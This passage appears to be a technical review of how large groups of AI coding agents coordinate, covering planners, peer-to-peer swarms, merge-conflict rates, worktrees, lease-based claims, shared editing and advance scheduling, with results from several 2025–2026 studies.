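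Carlini split the problem by using GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled with the agents' compiler were not causing the fault. If it failed, the agent could move some of those files back to GCC and try again until it found the cause. Different agents tested different sets of files and so found different bugs. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the agents' compiler, so the agents later had to search for such pairs too.

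A planning agent might have noticed sooner that all the agents were working on one bug, but it would still have needed a way to find other bugs to assign. In this case, a trusted program that already did the same job as the one being built made that possible, but many projects have no such program to use as a reference.

After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler. It could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processors, although on one of them it relied on GCC for a small part of the start-up code. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added CI to catch this.

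The result shows only that 16 agents could manage without a planning agent, because Carlini did not run the same project with a planner or with a single agent. He did much of a planner's work himself. He designed the tests that the agents chose from and worked out how to split the kernel problem. He also gave some agents permanent jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

### Up to 1,024 agents without a planner

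Microsoft's Agensh leaves more of this to the agents. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, gave every agent the same prompt apart from an identification number, and told them that they were all equal. Each agent repeats five steps:

1. It reads the goal, the current state of the code, and the other agents' messages and findings.
2. It announces the piece of work it is taking and settles any overlap by direct message.
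3. It does the work and posts discoveries that may help others.
4. It checks the result and keeps revising until the result meets the requirements of the task.
5. It merges the work into the main branch, resolves any conflict and posts a summary.

The agents share a Git server, a chat service and a board of short notes. They post notes to claim work, record confirmed facts or warn that an approach failed. New notes reach the other agents while they are working, attached to the result of their next call to a shared tool. Agents only ever add notes to the board, so none of them has to wait for a lock. Two agents can still claim overlapping work, and they then have to resolve the overlap themselves.

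Zhan and colleagues tested Agensh on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild an existing program. The agents can run the original but cannot read its code or access the internet. A hidden test suite then compares the copy's behaviour with the original's. The researchers chose the five hardest of the benchmark's 200 tasks, including the document converter pandoc and the video tool FFmpeg, and allowed six hours for each. All the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

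On average, one agent passed 19.3% of the tests, eight passed 20.7%, 32 passed 26.5% and 128 passed 28.8%. Only pandoc had a run with 1,024 agents. Its score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. Larger groups also progressed faster. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, while eight agents took until the 90-minute check.

The gains took far more computing, because the larger groups ran many more agents for the same amount of time. Going from 128 agents to 1,024 added only about four points on pandoc. Zhan and colleagues did not report the cost of the runs or the number of conflicts, and they did not check the security of the resulting programs.

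In the logs, agents divided responsibilities without being told to. With eight agents on gromacs, a molecular simulation program, workers agreed on how their modules would connect and then built them separately. In a group of 32 rebuilding the PHP programming language, several agents approved a change, another found a case in which it failed, and the approvals were withdrawn until the author had fixed it. Agents in groups of 128 began choosing reviewers by their past experience. Among the 1,024 agents on pandoc, some specialised in merging other agents' work. An agent that had written a change could ask several of them to merge it and give the job to the first that replied. The researchers picked these episodes from the logs, so they don't show how often agents cooperated this well.

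Agensh also started its agents gradually, one every 30 seconds for the first hour and one every three seconds after that. The last of the 1,024 joined about an hour and three quarters into the run, when there was already code to read and a list of claims to work around. This may have mattered a lot, because copies of the same model tend to make the same choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch with the same name.

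### Whether Agensh contradicts Cursor

The Agensh results show that equal agents do not always stall, but the two experiments differed too much to show that Cursor was wrong to add planners. Cursor's agents used older models and coordinated through one file, while the Agensh agents could talk to each other and see each other's findings within minutes. The Agensh agents could also run the original program to find out exactly what was still missing, which made hard tasks easier to identify and check.

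Zhan and colleagues compared their groups with a single agent, but not with a group of the same size under a planner. The nearest comparison comes from Factory, a company that sells coding agents. In *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks*, Luan (2026) ran some of the same ProgramBench tasks with an orchestrator, an implementer and a validator. The validator wrote its own checks before the implementer started and kept them secret, and the orchestrator used the results to decide what the implementer should do next.

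With GPT-5.6 Sol, this small team scored 59.0% on pandoc, slightly more than the 1,024 agents in Agensh. However, it typically ran for about a day instead of six hours and used a higher reasoning setting. Luan ran each task only once and credits the gains mainly to the independent checks. The result suggests that a good way of finding unfinished work can matter as much as having many agents, but it doesn't show whether Agensh would have done better with a planner.

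Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents the same task, building a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, but varied how they were organised. Some groups could form their own teams, some had set roles, and some had a "CEO" agent that assigned work to the others. The prompts made little difference, and the games were bad in all three cases. This is only weak evidence against planners, since the "CEO" was an ordinary agent with a title and instructions, whereas Cursor separates planning from coding and gives each planner its own part of the project.

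Model choice made a clearer difference in Anthropic's experiment. In groups of 80, agents using Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests but merged few of them, while agents using newer models merged most of theirs. Agents using Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview did so largely by avoiding one another's files, whereas agents using Sonnet 5 did so even though they worked on shared files. Better models probably explain part of the difference between Cursor's early experience and Agensh, but agents can also achieve a high merge rate by hardly working together.

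A planner has a clearer advantage when agents are unaware that their tasks interact. Mediratta and colleagues tested pairs of requests designed to interfere with each other. An orchestrator that had both requests satisfied both in 58% of cases, compared with 16% for two agents unaware of each other.

### Problems that planners did not prevent

In July 2026, Cursor compared its earlier planner-and-worker system with a new version by having each swarm of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database engine, in Rust (Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Cursor scored the results with a suite of millions of database queries that the agents did not know about.

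Both versions had planners, yet the old one could still fail badly. These are the results when all the planners and workers used the model Grok 4.5:

| | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Rust packages | 54 | 9 |
| Test score | Paused at about two hours | 80% after four hours |

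Cursor also tested three other combinations of models. After four hours, the new swarm scored between 73% and 85% across all four combinations, and the old one between 11% and 77%. The new swarm later reached 100% in every run. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as the planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as the worker, the old swarm eventually reached 100% too, but with 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 for the new one.

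Much of the extra code probably came from planners duplicating each other's work. After a root planner divides a project, each subplanner sees mainly its own part, so two of them may decide they need the same component. The old Grok run produced three separate SQL packages. Cursor now tells planners to make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and to ensure that no two subplanners have to decide the same question.

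Planners that were aware of each other could still choose different designs for the same files and keep reversing each other's changes. A merge tool can't determine what the code should do, so Cursor now has agents record design decisions in shared documents, and another agent reconciles documents that contradict each other.

In January, Lin wrote that workers could resolve merge conflicts themselves, which was one reason for removing the integrator. By July he had found that they were bad at it and tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. The new swarm sends each conflict to an agent that wrote neither change. This agent is less likely to hold up everyone else than the old integrator was, because it handles only the changes that conflict rather than every change.

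Some files grew very large because many workers each added a few lines. Each addition was reasonable, and no task included keeping the file small. In the old Grok run, 1,173 different agents worked on the most contested file. In the new system, a worker can report an oversized file, and the system then blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it into smaller modules.

Workers were also reluctant to change core code, even when that was the right solution. Lin thinks the models learned this caution from working on existing projects alongside people. Working around a bad core design keeps each change small, but the workarounds accumulate. Cursor now lets an agent make a focused change to core code outside its own task and leave a comment explaining why. The code that depends on the old design then fails to compile, and the agents responsible for it read the comment and update their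 parts. This relies on Rust's compiler to detect the mismatch, which Python would not do before the program runs.

Cursor made these changes to the new swarm at the same time as it added a version control system built for agents, several layers of reviewers, and a shared guide that the agents wrote for each other. Lin suspects that the reviewers contributed a lot, but Cursor published no runs with one part removed, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the neutral merge agent or any other change.

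Conflicts also fell less per commit than in total, because the new swarm made about one seventieth as many commits. The old run had about one conflict per commit. If the new swarm kept up its early pace for four hours, it made about 2,000 commits, so just under 1,000 conflicts would be nearly one for every two commits. The greater change was that the agents stopped making tens of thousands of changes that achieved little.

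The cheapest run that Cursor formally scored used Opus 4.8 to plan and Composer 2.5 to do the work. It cost $1,339, compared with $10,565 for a run with GPT-5.5 in both roles, and the scores were similar. Lin concludes that only a few decisions in a large project need the most capable model. Cursor did not test a cheap planner with expensive workers, which would have been a useful check on this conclusion. Cursor had also wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, which worked well in Agensh, but the model went into runaway spirals in Cursor's system, and there was no time to adjust the prompts. A model's success in one harness is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in another.

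The test suite checked whether the new databases answered queries correctly. A database must also keep its data intact if the computer loses power and withstand malicious input, but a perfect score on those queries is little evidence that it can do either. Cursor reviewed the code for cheating and shortcuts but had not analysed it in depth when it published the results.

### When extra agents are worth it

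People already use large groups of agents on real software. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that 64 copies of a pre-release Fable 5 did most of the work of rewriting Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, in another language. They wrote over a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. At such prices, it matters whether a group does better than a single agent with the same resources.

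Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* with 260 combinations of models, tasks and types of organisation. They gave single agents and groups the same overall budget of steps, so that a group could not outperform a single agent just by doing more work. Some groups had an orchestrator, some discussed the task as equals, and some combined the two. In the rest, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers.

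The best type of organisation depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question separately, groups with an orchestrator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of group scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

The coding tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. Single agents solved 52.2% of them, compared with 50.6% for groups with an orchestrator, 49.4% for groups of equals and 44.4% for groups whose agents worked separately. Kim and colleagues used only 20 of the tasks with each of eight models, so the gap between a single agent and an orchestrated group is two or three attempts out of about 160. The results give no sign that groups help with ordinary bug fixes, but the sample is too small to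 show that an orchestrator does harm.

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. Above that level, the effort of coordinating tends to outweigh the improvement still possible. This fits Agensh, where one agent scored only 19% on average and a larger group did better. The estimate is rough because it comes from a statistical model that explains only about 37% of the variation in results on new data, and from groups of at most four agents using models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

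The paper also reports that independent agents "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups with an orchestrator. These numbers estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of failed tasks. On the coding tasks, independent agents failed about 1.16 times as often as a single agent, and orchestrated groups about 1.03 times as often. Orchestrated groups did better on both measures, but the difference in failure rates was far smaller than the difference in error amplification.

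Larger coding jobs give a planner more to divide. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) tested a manager with several engineer agents on two kinds of long task: writing Python libraries from a skeleton (Commit0) and reproducing the code behind research papers (PaperBench). The manager works out how the parts of the program depend on each other, and assigns a part only after everything it depends on is on the main branch. Each engineer works in a Git worktree, a separate working folder attached to the same repository. If an engineer's change causes a conflict, that engineer has to update its copy, resolve the conflict and resubmit the change.

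The managed groups scored higher with all three models:

| Model | PaperBench, one agent | PaperBench, manager and two engineers | Commit0, one agent | Commit0, manager and four engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 63.3% | 53.1% | 59.1% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5% | 36.1% | 42.3% | 57.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 38.0% | 45.4% | 42.9% | 46.5% |

Claude gained about six points on both benchmarks even though it was already above the 45% level. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Geng and Neubig did not hold the budget constant. On Commit0, Claude's managed group cost about four times as much as the single agent. It also took more than twice as long, because the engineers worked in parallel but had to merge and test their changes in turn. Extra steps alone probably do not explain the gain, since doubling a single agent's step limit made little difference and sometimes lowered its score.

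Separate workspaces accounted for part of the improvement. In one comparison, the manager put all the Claude engineers in the same folder and told them to stay out of each other's files. Their PaperBench score fell to 55.5%, below a single agent's. On Commit0, where the program's structure was clear from the start, they still beat the single agent but scored three points lower than engineers with separate folders. So dividing the tasks well is not enough if agents can overwrite each other's unfinished work.

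The manager could also hurt the group's results by failing to assign important work. One Commit0 task depended heavily on a file called autodiff.py. The group passed only 8.7% of the tests in a run where the manager never assigned that file, and 34.3% in a run where it did. A single agent passed 17.4%. Increasing the number of engineers from two to four raised the average Commit0 score, but eight did worse than four, partly because the manager had more work to divide and track. Geng and Neubig did not test engineers without a manager, so their results support combining a manager with separate workspaces but don't show that the manager was essential.

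In *AsynCodeBench*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the manager's contribution. They divided 19 programming tasks into parts in advance and gave the same parts to groups with and without a manager. Some managers could only inspect the work and give feedback, while others could also repair the combined code. They tested ten open-weight models, and no arrangement helped all of them. With Qwen3.6-27B, working separately without a manager lowered the share of working connections between parts by about 15 percentage points compared with a single agent, and a manager that could make repairs raised it by about 26. With the newer and stronger Qwen3.8-27B, a single agent got 77% of the connections right, while the group with the same kind of manager got only 65%.

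Zhang and colleagues checked these connections, such as a function that one agent writes and another agent's code has to call, separately from the ordinary tests. Among the 190 results from groups whose manager could only give feedback, 32 passed at least 80% of the ordinary tests while fewer than half of their connections worked. In 26 of those 32, no connections worked.

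## Collisions between parallel changes

Agents can write code that passes their own tests but doesn't work together. Git reports only the incompatibilities that appear as textual conflicts. Researchers have counted these textual conflicts in open-source projects, where agents usually work without a common plan.

### How often open pull requests conflict

Xu and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) opened in 2,807 GitHub repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. About 79% of these pull requests were open at the same time as another agent-written one in the same repository. In 99.5% of the overlapping pairs, both pull requests came from the same product (for example, from two Codex sessions).

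To find out how many of these pairs conflict, the researchers merged 747 of them with each other, using Git's ordinary three-way merge. They took one same-agent pair from each of 625 repositories, and one cross-agent pair from each of the 122 repositories that had any. In 31 cases the commits had disappeared or had no common ancestor. The rest gave these results:

| | Pairs merged | Textual conflicts | Rate | 95% interval |
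|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent | 601 | 119 | 19.8% | 16.8–23.2% |
| Different agents | 115 | 48 | 41.7% | 33.1–50.9% |

Pairs of agents from different companies conflicted twice as often as same-agent pairs, but the two groups came mostly from different repositories, which may explain the difference. In a later paper, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026), the same three researchers, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, compared 60 repositories that had a pair of each kind. In these, 17 of the same-agent pairs and 26 of the cross-agent pairs conflicted, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The researchers no longer claim that mixing vendors makes conflicts more likely.

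In 57.6% of the reported conflicts, both agents had changed the same part of a file. In another 26.8%, one agent had edited a file that the other had deleted, and in 15.1% both had created a file with the same name but different contents. Of the affected files, 84.4% contained source code and only 3.9% were dependency lists, which programmers often blame for merge conflicts.

Nearly half of the conflicts, 79 out of 167, were between pull requests that had not edited any file in common. This can happen because Git compares both branches with their most recent common ancestor. Suppose one agent starts a branch from main on Monday and edits the payment code. On Wednesday a maintainer changes the same code on main, and on Friday a second agent starts a branch from the updated main and edits only the help page. The common ancestor is Monday's version of main, so the second agent's branch differs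 from it by the maintainer's change as well as the help page edit. Merging the two agents' branches then produces a conflict in the payment code because the first agent's branch is out of date.

Subramanian and colleagues rebuilt 48 of those 79 pairs from a common starting point, and all 48 then merged cleanly. They had no record of the main branch at the time, so they could not tell how many of the pull requests would have conflicted with it anyway. Of the 715 pairs with complete data, only 88 (about 12%) both conflicted and had an edited file in common. The 19.8% is therefore probably too high as a measure of how often agents collide directly with each other.

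It also understates wasted or broken work, because it leaves out build conflicts, semantic conflicts and duplicated effort. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 overlapping pairs with nearly identical titles, and 79.6% of these had no edited file in common. In some of those pairs, the agents may have done the same job in different files, and Git would merge both versions without reporting a conflict.

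In *AGENTICFLICT*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) merged each of 107,026 agent-written pull requests with its base, the branch it was meant to join, rather than with other open pull requests. They found conflicts in 27.67% of them. The sample contains only pull requests that were still open or had been closed without merging, because conflicts resolved before a merge leave little trace. Conflicts are one reason pull requests go unmerged, so the rate for all agent-written pull requests is probably lower.

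Larger pull requests conflicted more often, up to a point. The conflict rate was roughly 10% for pull requests with about two changed lines and nearly 30% for those with about 25, then levelled off at around a third for larger ones. The rate also varied by agent, from about 15% for Copilot to 32% for Codex, but this comparison does not control for how people used the agents or how long their pull requests stayed open.

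Merge conflicts were common before coding agents arrived. Ogenrwot and Businge cite a 2020 study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work. *How do Multiple Pull Requests Change the Same Code*, a 2018 study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, offers the closest human figures for pull requests that were open at the same time. It examined pull requests submitted in 2017 to 60 popular Java repositories. In 45 of them, more than 31% of pull requests changed lines that somebody else's open pull request also changed. Neither study merged random pairs as Xu and colleagues did, so these figures do not show whether agents collide more often than people.

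### What ten open changes would mean

A set of n open changes contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten changes make 45 pairs, and at a conflict rate of 19.8% per pair, about nine would conflict.

| Open changes | Pairs | Conflicting pairs at 19.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 20 | 190 | 38 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 243 |

Doubling the number of changes roughly quadruples the number of conflicts, so conflicts that are easy to manage with five agents may become difficult to manage with twenty.

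A real project with ten open changes may have more than nine conflicting pairs, or far fewer. Xu and colleagues took at most one pair of each kind from each repository, so a quiet project counted as much as a busy one, even though the ten busiest repositories held 91.4% of all pairs. Subramanian and colleagues examined 577,045 pairs, including those from the busy projects, and found that only 7.38% shared an edited file. At that rate, about three of the 45 pairs among ten changes would share one. A third of the pairs that shared files shared only configuration, documentation and similar files.

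Conflicts also cluster, because a single change can cause many of them. If one of the ten changes reformats every file, it can conflict with each of the other nine. Maintainers will not merge every change, and a conflict with a rejected pull request does not need to be resolved. The number of conflicts also depends on how the agents work. Cursor's two SQLite swarms produced very different numbers of conflicts on the same task.

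Subramanian and colleagues advise projects to test whether branches merge instead of predicting textual conflicts. In their logs, Git took a median of 0.02 seconds to test two branches once both were on the same computer, so it could check all 45 pairs among ten branches within seconds. Resolving conflicts takes longer. The team examined 1,469 conflicting passages from pairs that projects had eventually merged. In 76.2% of them, the final code matched one side's version or joined the two, and in the rest somebody had to write something else.

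### Separate working copies

The usual way to keep agents' changes separate is to give each agent its own Git worktree, where the agent edits and tests code on its own branch. The branches are then merged into the main branch one at a time. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls worktrees "the safest default for concurrent change" and recommends testing each branch before the merge and the combined code afterwards.

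In Claude Code, worktrees still share the repository's internal Git folder and project-level plugins. On most systems, if a person approves a command in one worktree and chooses "don't ask again", the approval applies in all the others. Letting one agent publish a test version of a website without asking therefore gives every agent in the project the same permission.

A worktree also postpones conflicts until the agents have finished, when their designs may already be incompatible. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces an alternative called STORM, in which all the agents work in one folder. STORM gives every file a version number and records which versions each agent has read. When an agent tries to save an edit, STORM checks whether any of the files it read have changed since. If one has, STORM rejects the edit and sends back the current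 text so the agent can revise its work. This is the optimistic concurrency control that Cursor tried on its task list, applied to the code itself. It can also catch conflicts between edits to different lines. For example, if one agent reads a function's definition and another then renames the function, STORM rejects the first agent's attempt to save a call to the old name because the file containing the definition has changed.

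The researchers tested it on a set of 16 Python libraries that agents had to fill in, with a manager and up to four engineers. The table gives the average share of tests passed per library:

| Model | One agent | Separate worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM beat worktrees with all three models, but it beat a single agent only with Sonnet. When every test counts equally, which gives large libraries more weight, STORM came first with all three. The poor results for worktrees contradict those of Geng and Neubig, whose managed groups used worktrees and beat single agents on the same kind of task. The two teams used different models, so worktrees may suit some models and libraries better than others.

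Dividing the work carefully did not remove the overlap. With four engineers, 91.4% of the manager's tasks covered a single file, yet 21.7% of first-round tasks overlapped with another engineer's files. With eight engineers, that share rose to 35.1%.

### Claims and locks

An agent can also announce what it is about to do, so that others choose something else. Cursor's lock file and the task files in Carlini's compiler project both worked this way. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, describes grite, an open-source system that keeps such claims inside Git and needs no server of its own:

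1. An agent fetches the latest task records along with the code. grite stores them under Git refs, named pointers like those for branches, so they do not clutter the project's files.
2. To claim a task, the agent records a lease, which is a claim with an expiry time. Other agents that see the lease leave the task alone.
3. The agent renews the lease while it works, then releases it and marks the task as closed. If the agent crashes, the lease runs out.
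4. Agents exchange records through Git's normal fetch and push commands. Every copy applies the records in the same order, so all copies end up in the same state.

The price of having no server is that two agents can claim the same task before either has received the other's record.

Sarkar compared three arrangements with 32 simulated agents:

| | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Conflicting edits to task records | Different tasks finished per round |
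|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Leases only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Leases and a record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

With leases alone, most of the repeated work continued. A lease stops two agents from doing a task at the same time, but once the first agent finishes and releases it, another can do the task again. Carlini's agents also deleted their claims, but they could tell from the test suite what still needed doing.

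These agents were simple programs that chose from a list of abstract tasks and always obeyed the leases. They also had to skip any task recorded as finished, so the result of zero follows almost directly from the rules. We cannot tell from the experiment how much a group of AI models would gain.

Grite's log may be its more useful part, because it records every claim, refusal, expiry and overwrite. A project's pull requests show only the work that got that far, so a maintainer who judges a group of agents by them can easily miss how much work was wasted. If two agents race to fix a bug and the slower one gives up, the history contains one ordinary pull request, and an agent that keeps being refused a task leaves no trace there. In a separate run with heavy competition for tasks, Sarkar's programs found 128 cases of agents being refused repeatedly under leases alone, and 12 when agents could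 also see which tasks were finished. Pull requests would have revealed none of these cases, and only some of the 180 repeated tasks in the leases-only run.

Grite does not force agents to respect leases. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) proposes a stricter system that routes every edit through a program that can reject it. Before starting, an agent declares which files or parts of files it will change and which it might need to change later. The program lets compatible tasks run together and makes the others wait. When an agent first tries to edit something it declared as a possible change, the program checks again for conflicts with work under way. It blocks any edit that the agent did not declare.

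Nikolaev tested Claim Plane on six pairs of programming tasks. Agents working in parallel without it got both tasks right in two pairs. Agents using Claim Plane got all six pairs right when it reserved every file they might need from the start, but every pair then had to run one task after the other. When it reserved the uncertain files only as agents needed them, half the pairs could run in parallel and three pairs succeeded. Ordinary sequential runs got four pairs right. With six pairs and one run of each, chance could explain most of these differences, but the results show how a cautious claim system can eliminate the parallel work it was meant to protect.

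### Live shared editing

Several people can type in one online document without overwriting each other, and some researchers have given coding agents the same ability. The usual technique is a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT. Roughly, it gives each inserted character an identity and a place relative to its neighbours, so every copy ends up with the same text whatever order the edits arrive in.

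In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), agents coordinated only by watching the shared code. No merge failed, but the agents ranged from 21.1% faster to 39.4% slower, depending on the task. A CRDT guarantees that every agent sees the same text, but that text may still be bad code. If two agents insert incompatible versions of a function in the same place, the file keeps both and the program breaks.

Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, therefore added claims to the shared editing. They start from the chance that agents collide when each picks a file at random. With N agents and K files, the chance that at least two pick the same one is

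p = 1 − (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

If each agent edits one of five files at random, the chance that at least two edit the same file is 1 − 4/5, or 20%, for two agents and 1 − (4/5 × 3/5 × 2/5), or about 81%, for four. Agents built on the same model probably collide more often, as Anthropic's 18 identically named branches suggest.

In AgentRoom, each agent has instructions to go through six steps:

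1. Look up what the other agents are doing.
2. Claim each file it plans to create.
3. If another agent already holds the claim, choose a different file.
4. Write the claimed files, which the others can see as they change.
5. Check for news between subtasks.
6. Announce when it has finished.

AgentRoom refuses an agent's claim on a file that another agent holds, but it does not stop the agent from writing to it anyway. Sometimes this helped. In one run, an agent corrected a routing error in its teammate's file, which a strict lock would have blocked. In a small comparison on another task, claims worked better than chat. Two agents using only chat announced their claims at the same moment, neither noticed the clash, and the run failed.

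The main comparison asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write a financial ledger of at least 15 files. The same model also graded the results, from 0 to 1:

| Arrangement | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in sequence, with set roles | 6 | 0.333 |
| Two agents in separate copies, files combined afterwards | 12 | 0.456 |
| One agent | 32 | 0.544 |
| Two agents, shared editing only | 11 | 0.575 |
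| Shared editing and instructions to cooperate | 7 | 0.588 |
| Full AgentRoom, with claims and messages | 14 | 0.669 |

Cho and Lee conclude that coordination matters more than having several agents or a shared text. The order of the averages fits this, but the difference between instructions and the full system is small enough to be chance. The experiment also put the separate copies at an unfair disadvantage. When both agents had written a file with the same name, it kept the later one and silently discarded the other, whereas Git would have reported a conflict. The result is therefore a good argument against combining files carelessly, but it is little evidence about how worktrees perform with a proper merge.

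A firmer finding was that single agents often gave up early and left little more than a stub. This happened in 40 of 131 single-agent runs, compared with 5 of 94 runs for pairs in AgentRoom, but it concerns persistence more than collisions. Adding agents beyond two did not help on the ledger, where the average fell to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four.

### Scheduling the work in advance

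A planner that knows which files each task will touch can arrange the work so that the tasks do not meet. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, built such a planner, an ordinary program with no AI model in it, and a benchmark called NP-Bench to test it. Four small tasks for an invoicing website show how it works:

| Task | Edits | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the login page | login.py | – |
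| 2. Add a monthly total | totals.py | invoice.py |
| 3. Store amounts in cents | invoice.py | – |
| 4. Add due dates | invoice.py | – |

The planner proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for dependencies. Tasks 3 and 4 edit invoice.py, on which task 2 relies, so task 2 has to merge after both.
2. It gives each file to the first task on the list that edits it. Task 3 gets invoice.py. The planner marks task 4, which wanted the same file, and task 2, whose input may change, because both need special instructions.
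3. It sets the merge order by repeatedly taking the first task that is not waiting for another. This gives 1, 3, 4, 2.
4. It goes through the tasks in that order and puts each into the earliest batch where no other task edits the same file. Tasks 1, 3 and 2 form the first batch, and task 4 goes into a second.

The agent writing the monthly total can start at the same time as the agent changing the amounts to cents, because they edit different files. But the agent writing the total learns of the change before it starts, and it merges its work last.

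Without that information, the merge would succeed and the total would be wrong. NP-Bench contains this very change, in which one agent replaces an invoice's "amount" in dollars with "amountCents". Suppose there are two invoices, for $12.50 and $7.50:

```
Before:  {"amount": 12.50}       {"amount": 7.50}
After:   {"amountCents": 1250}   {"amountCents": 750}

total = sum(invoice.get("amount", 0) for invoice in invoices)
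```

The second agent writes the last line while its copy still has the old format, and its test correctly gives $20. After the merge, no invoice has an "amount". The second agent's code counts a missing amount as zero, so the total is $0. If somebody corrects the field name but doesn't convert the unit, the total becomes $2,000. Git doesn't report a conflict because the agents edited different files. A merge queue would catch the mistake only if one of its tests checked a total calculated from invoices in the new format.

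Muku ran this change with live agents under three conditions. Some worked without coordination, some received a warning that a teammate might be editing the file, and some received a plan. A run counted as a success if the branches merged and the combined code used the new format correctly:

| Model | No coordination | Warning | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
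| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The difference is striking, but the plan included the exact new format and an instruction to write for it, while the warning indicated only that something might be changing. Muku acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the value of early notice from the value of better information. Nobody tested a late but detailed warning, which might have worked nearly as well.

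Human developers have found warnings useful. In 2020, Microsoft introduced a service that alerted developers when their open pull requests overlapped in ways likely to cause trouble. *ConE* (Maddila, Nagappan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the service checked 26,000 pull requests and issued 775 warnings, of which developers rated just over 70% useful. Those developers could click through to see what the other change did. The agents warned in NP-Bench had no such details, and their copies of the code lacked the information they needed.

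In nine scripted simulations, the planner produced a working result every time, while warnings did so four times and no coordination did so once. The simulated agents followed their instructions by design. Muku also tested whether live agents would stay out of a file that the planner had assigned to another agent. All five did, putting their new code in a separate file. In the invoicing example, a separate file would avoid a conflict, but the due dates might end up where no programmer would look for them.

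The planner's main weakness is that it needs a list of the files each task will touch. Muku entered these lists by hand. The overlaps in STORM suggest that an AI manager often gets them wrong, and predicting the files from a pull request's description is hard too. The best method that Subramanian and colleagues tried combined an AI model with other information available when the pull requests opened. Given one pair of pull requests that would edit a common file and one pair that would not, it ranked the first pair as more likely to overlap about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

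Wrong predictions about which files a change will edit can delay work or allow overlaps. Subramanian and colleagues replayed the history of 97 repositories under different schedules, assuming that agents would have written the same changes whenever they started. Running one pull request at a time removed every overlap in edited files, but the work took 167% longer in the median repository. A scheduler that knew exactly which files each change would edit took 33% longer. One that relied on predictions took 65% longer and avoided about 92% of the overlaps.

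Much of that delay would have prevented nothing, since even among pairs of merged pull requests that edited the same source files, only about 21% had a textual conflict. Where textual conflicts are the main worry, it seems better to let agents start at once and test their branches against each other often. A delay is easier to justify for a change like the one from dollars to cents, which Git would merge without warning.

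## Agents that work for different people

A scheduler can keep tasks from overlapping only if it receives all of them. In an open-source project, two people who don't know of each other may ask their agents for overlapping changes at about the same time, and nobody sees both requests until the pull requests arrive. Unless the agents discover the overlap while they work, the project has to resolve it afterwards.

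### Two requests for one line of code

Mediratta and colleagues built ParallACT to test this situation with pairs of agents. In Python, their sorting example, with one request to ignore capital letters and another for descending order, could look like this:

```
Original:        sorted(names)
First agent:     sorted(names, key=str.lower)
Second agent:    sorted(names, reverse=descending)
Both requests:   sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=descending)
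```

Suppose the names are anna, Bob and Carl. The original line gives Bob, Carl, anna, because Python sorts capitals first. Git reports a conflict because both agents rewrote that line. If a maintainer resolves it by keeping the second agent's version, the descending list is anna, Carl, Bob, and the first person's request is lost. Either agent could have written the last line if it had known that someone needed it.

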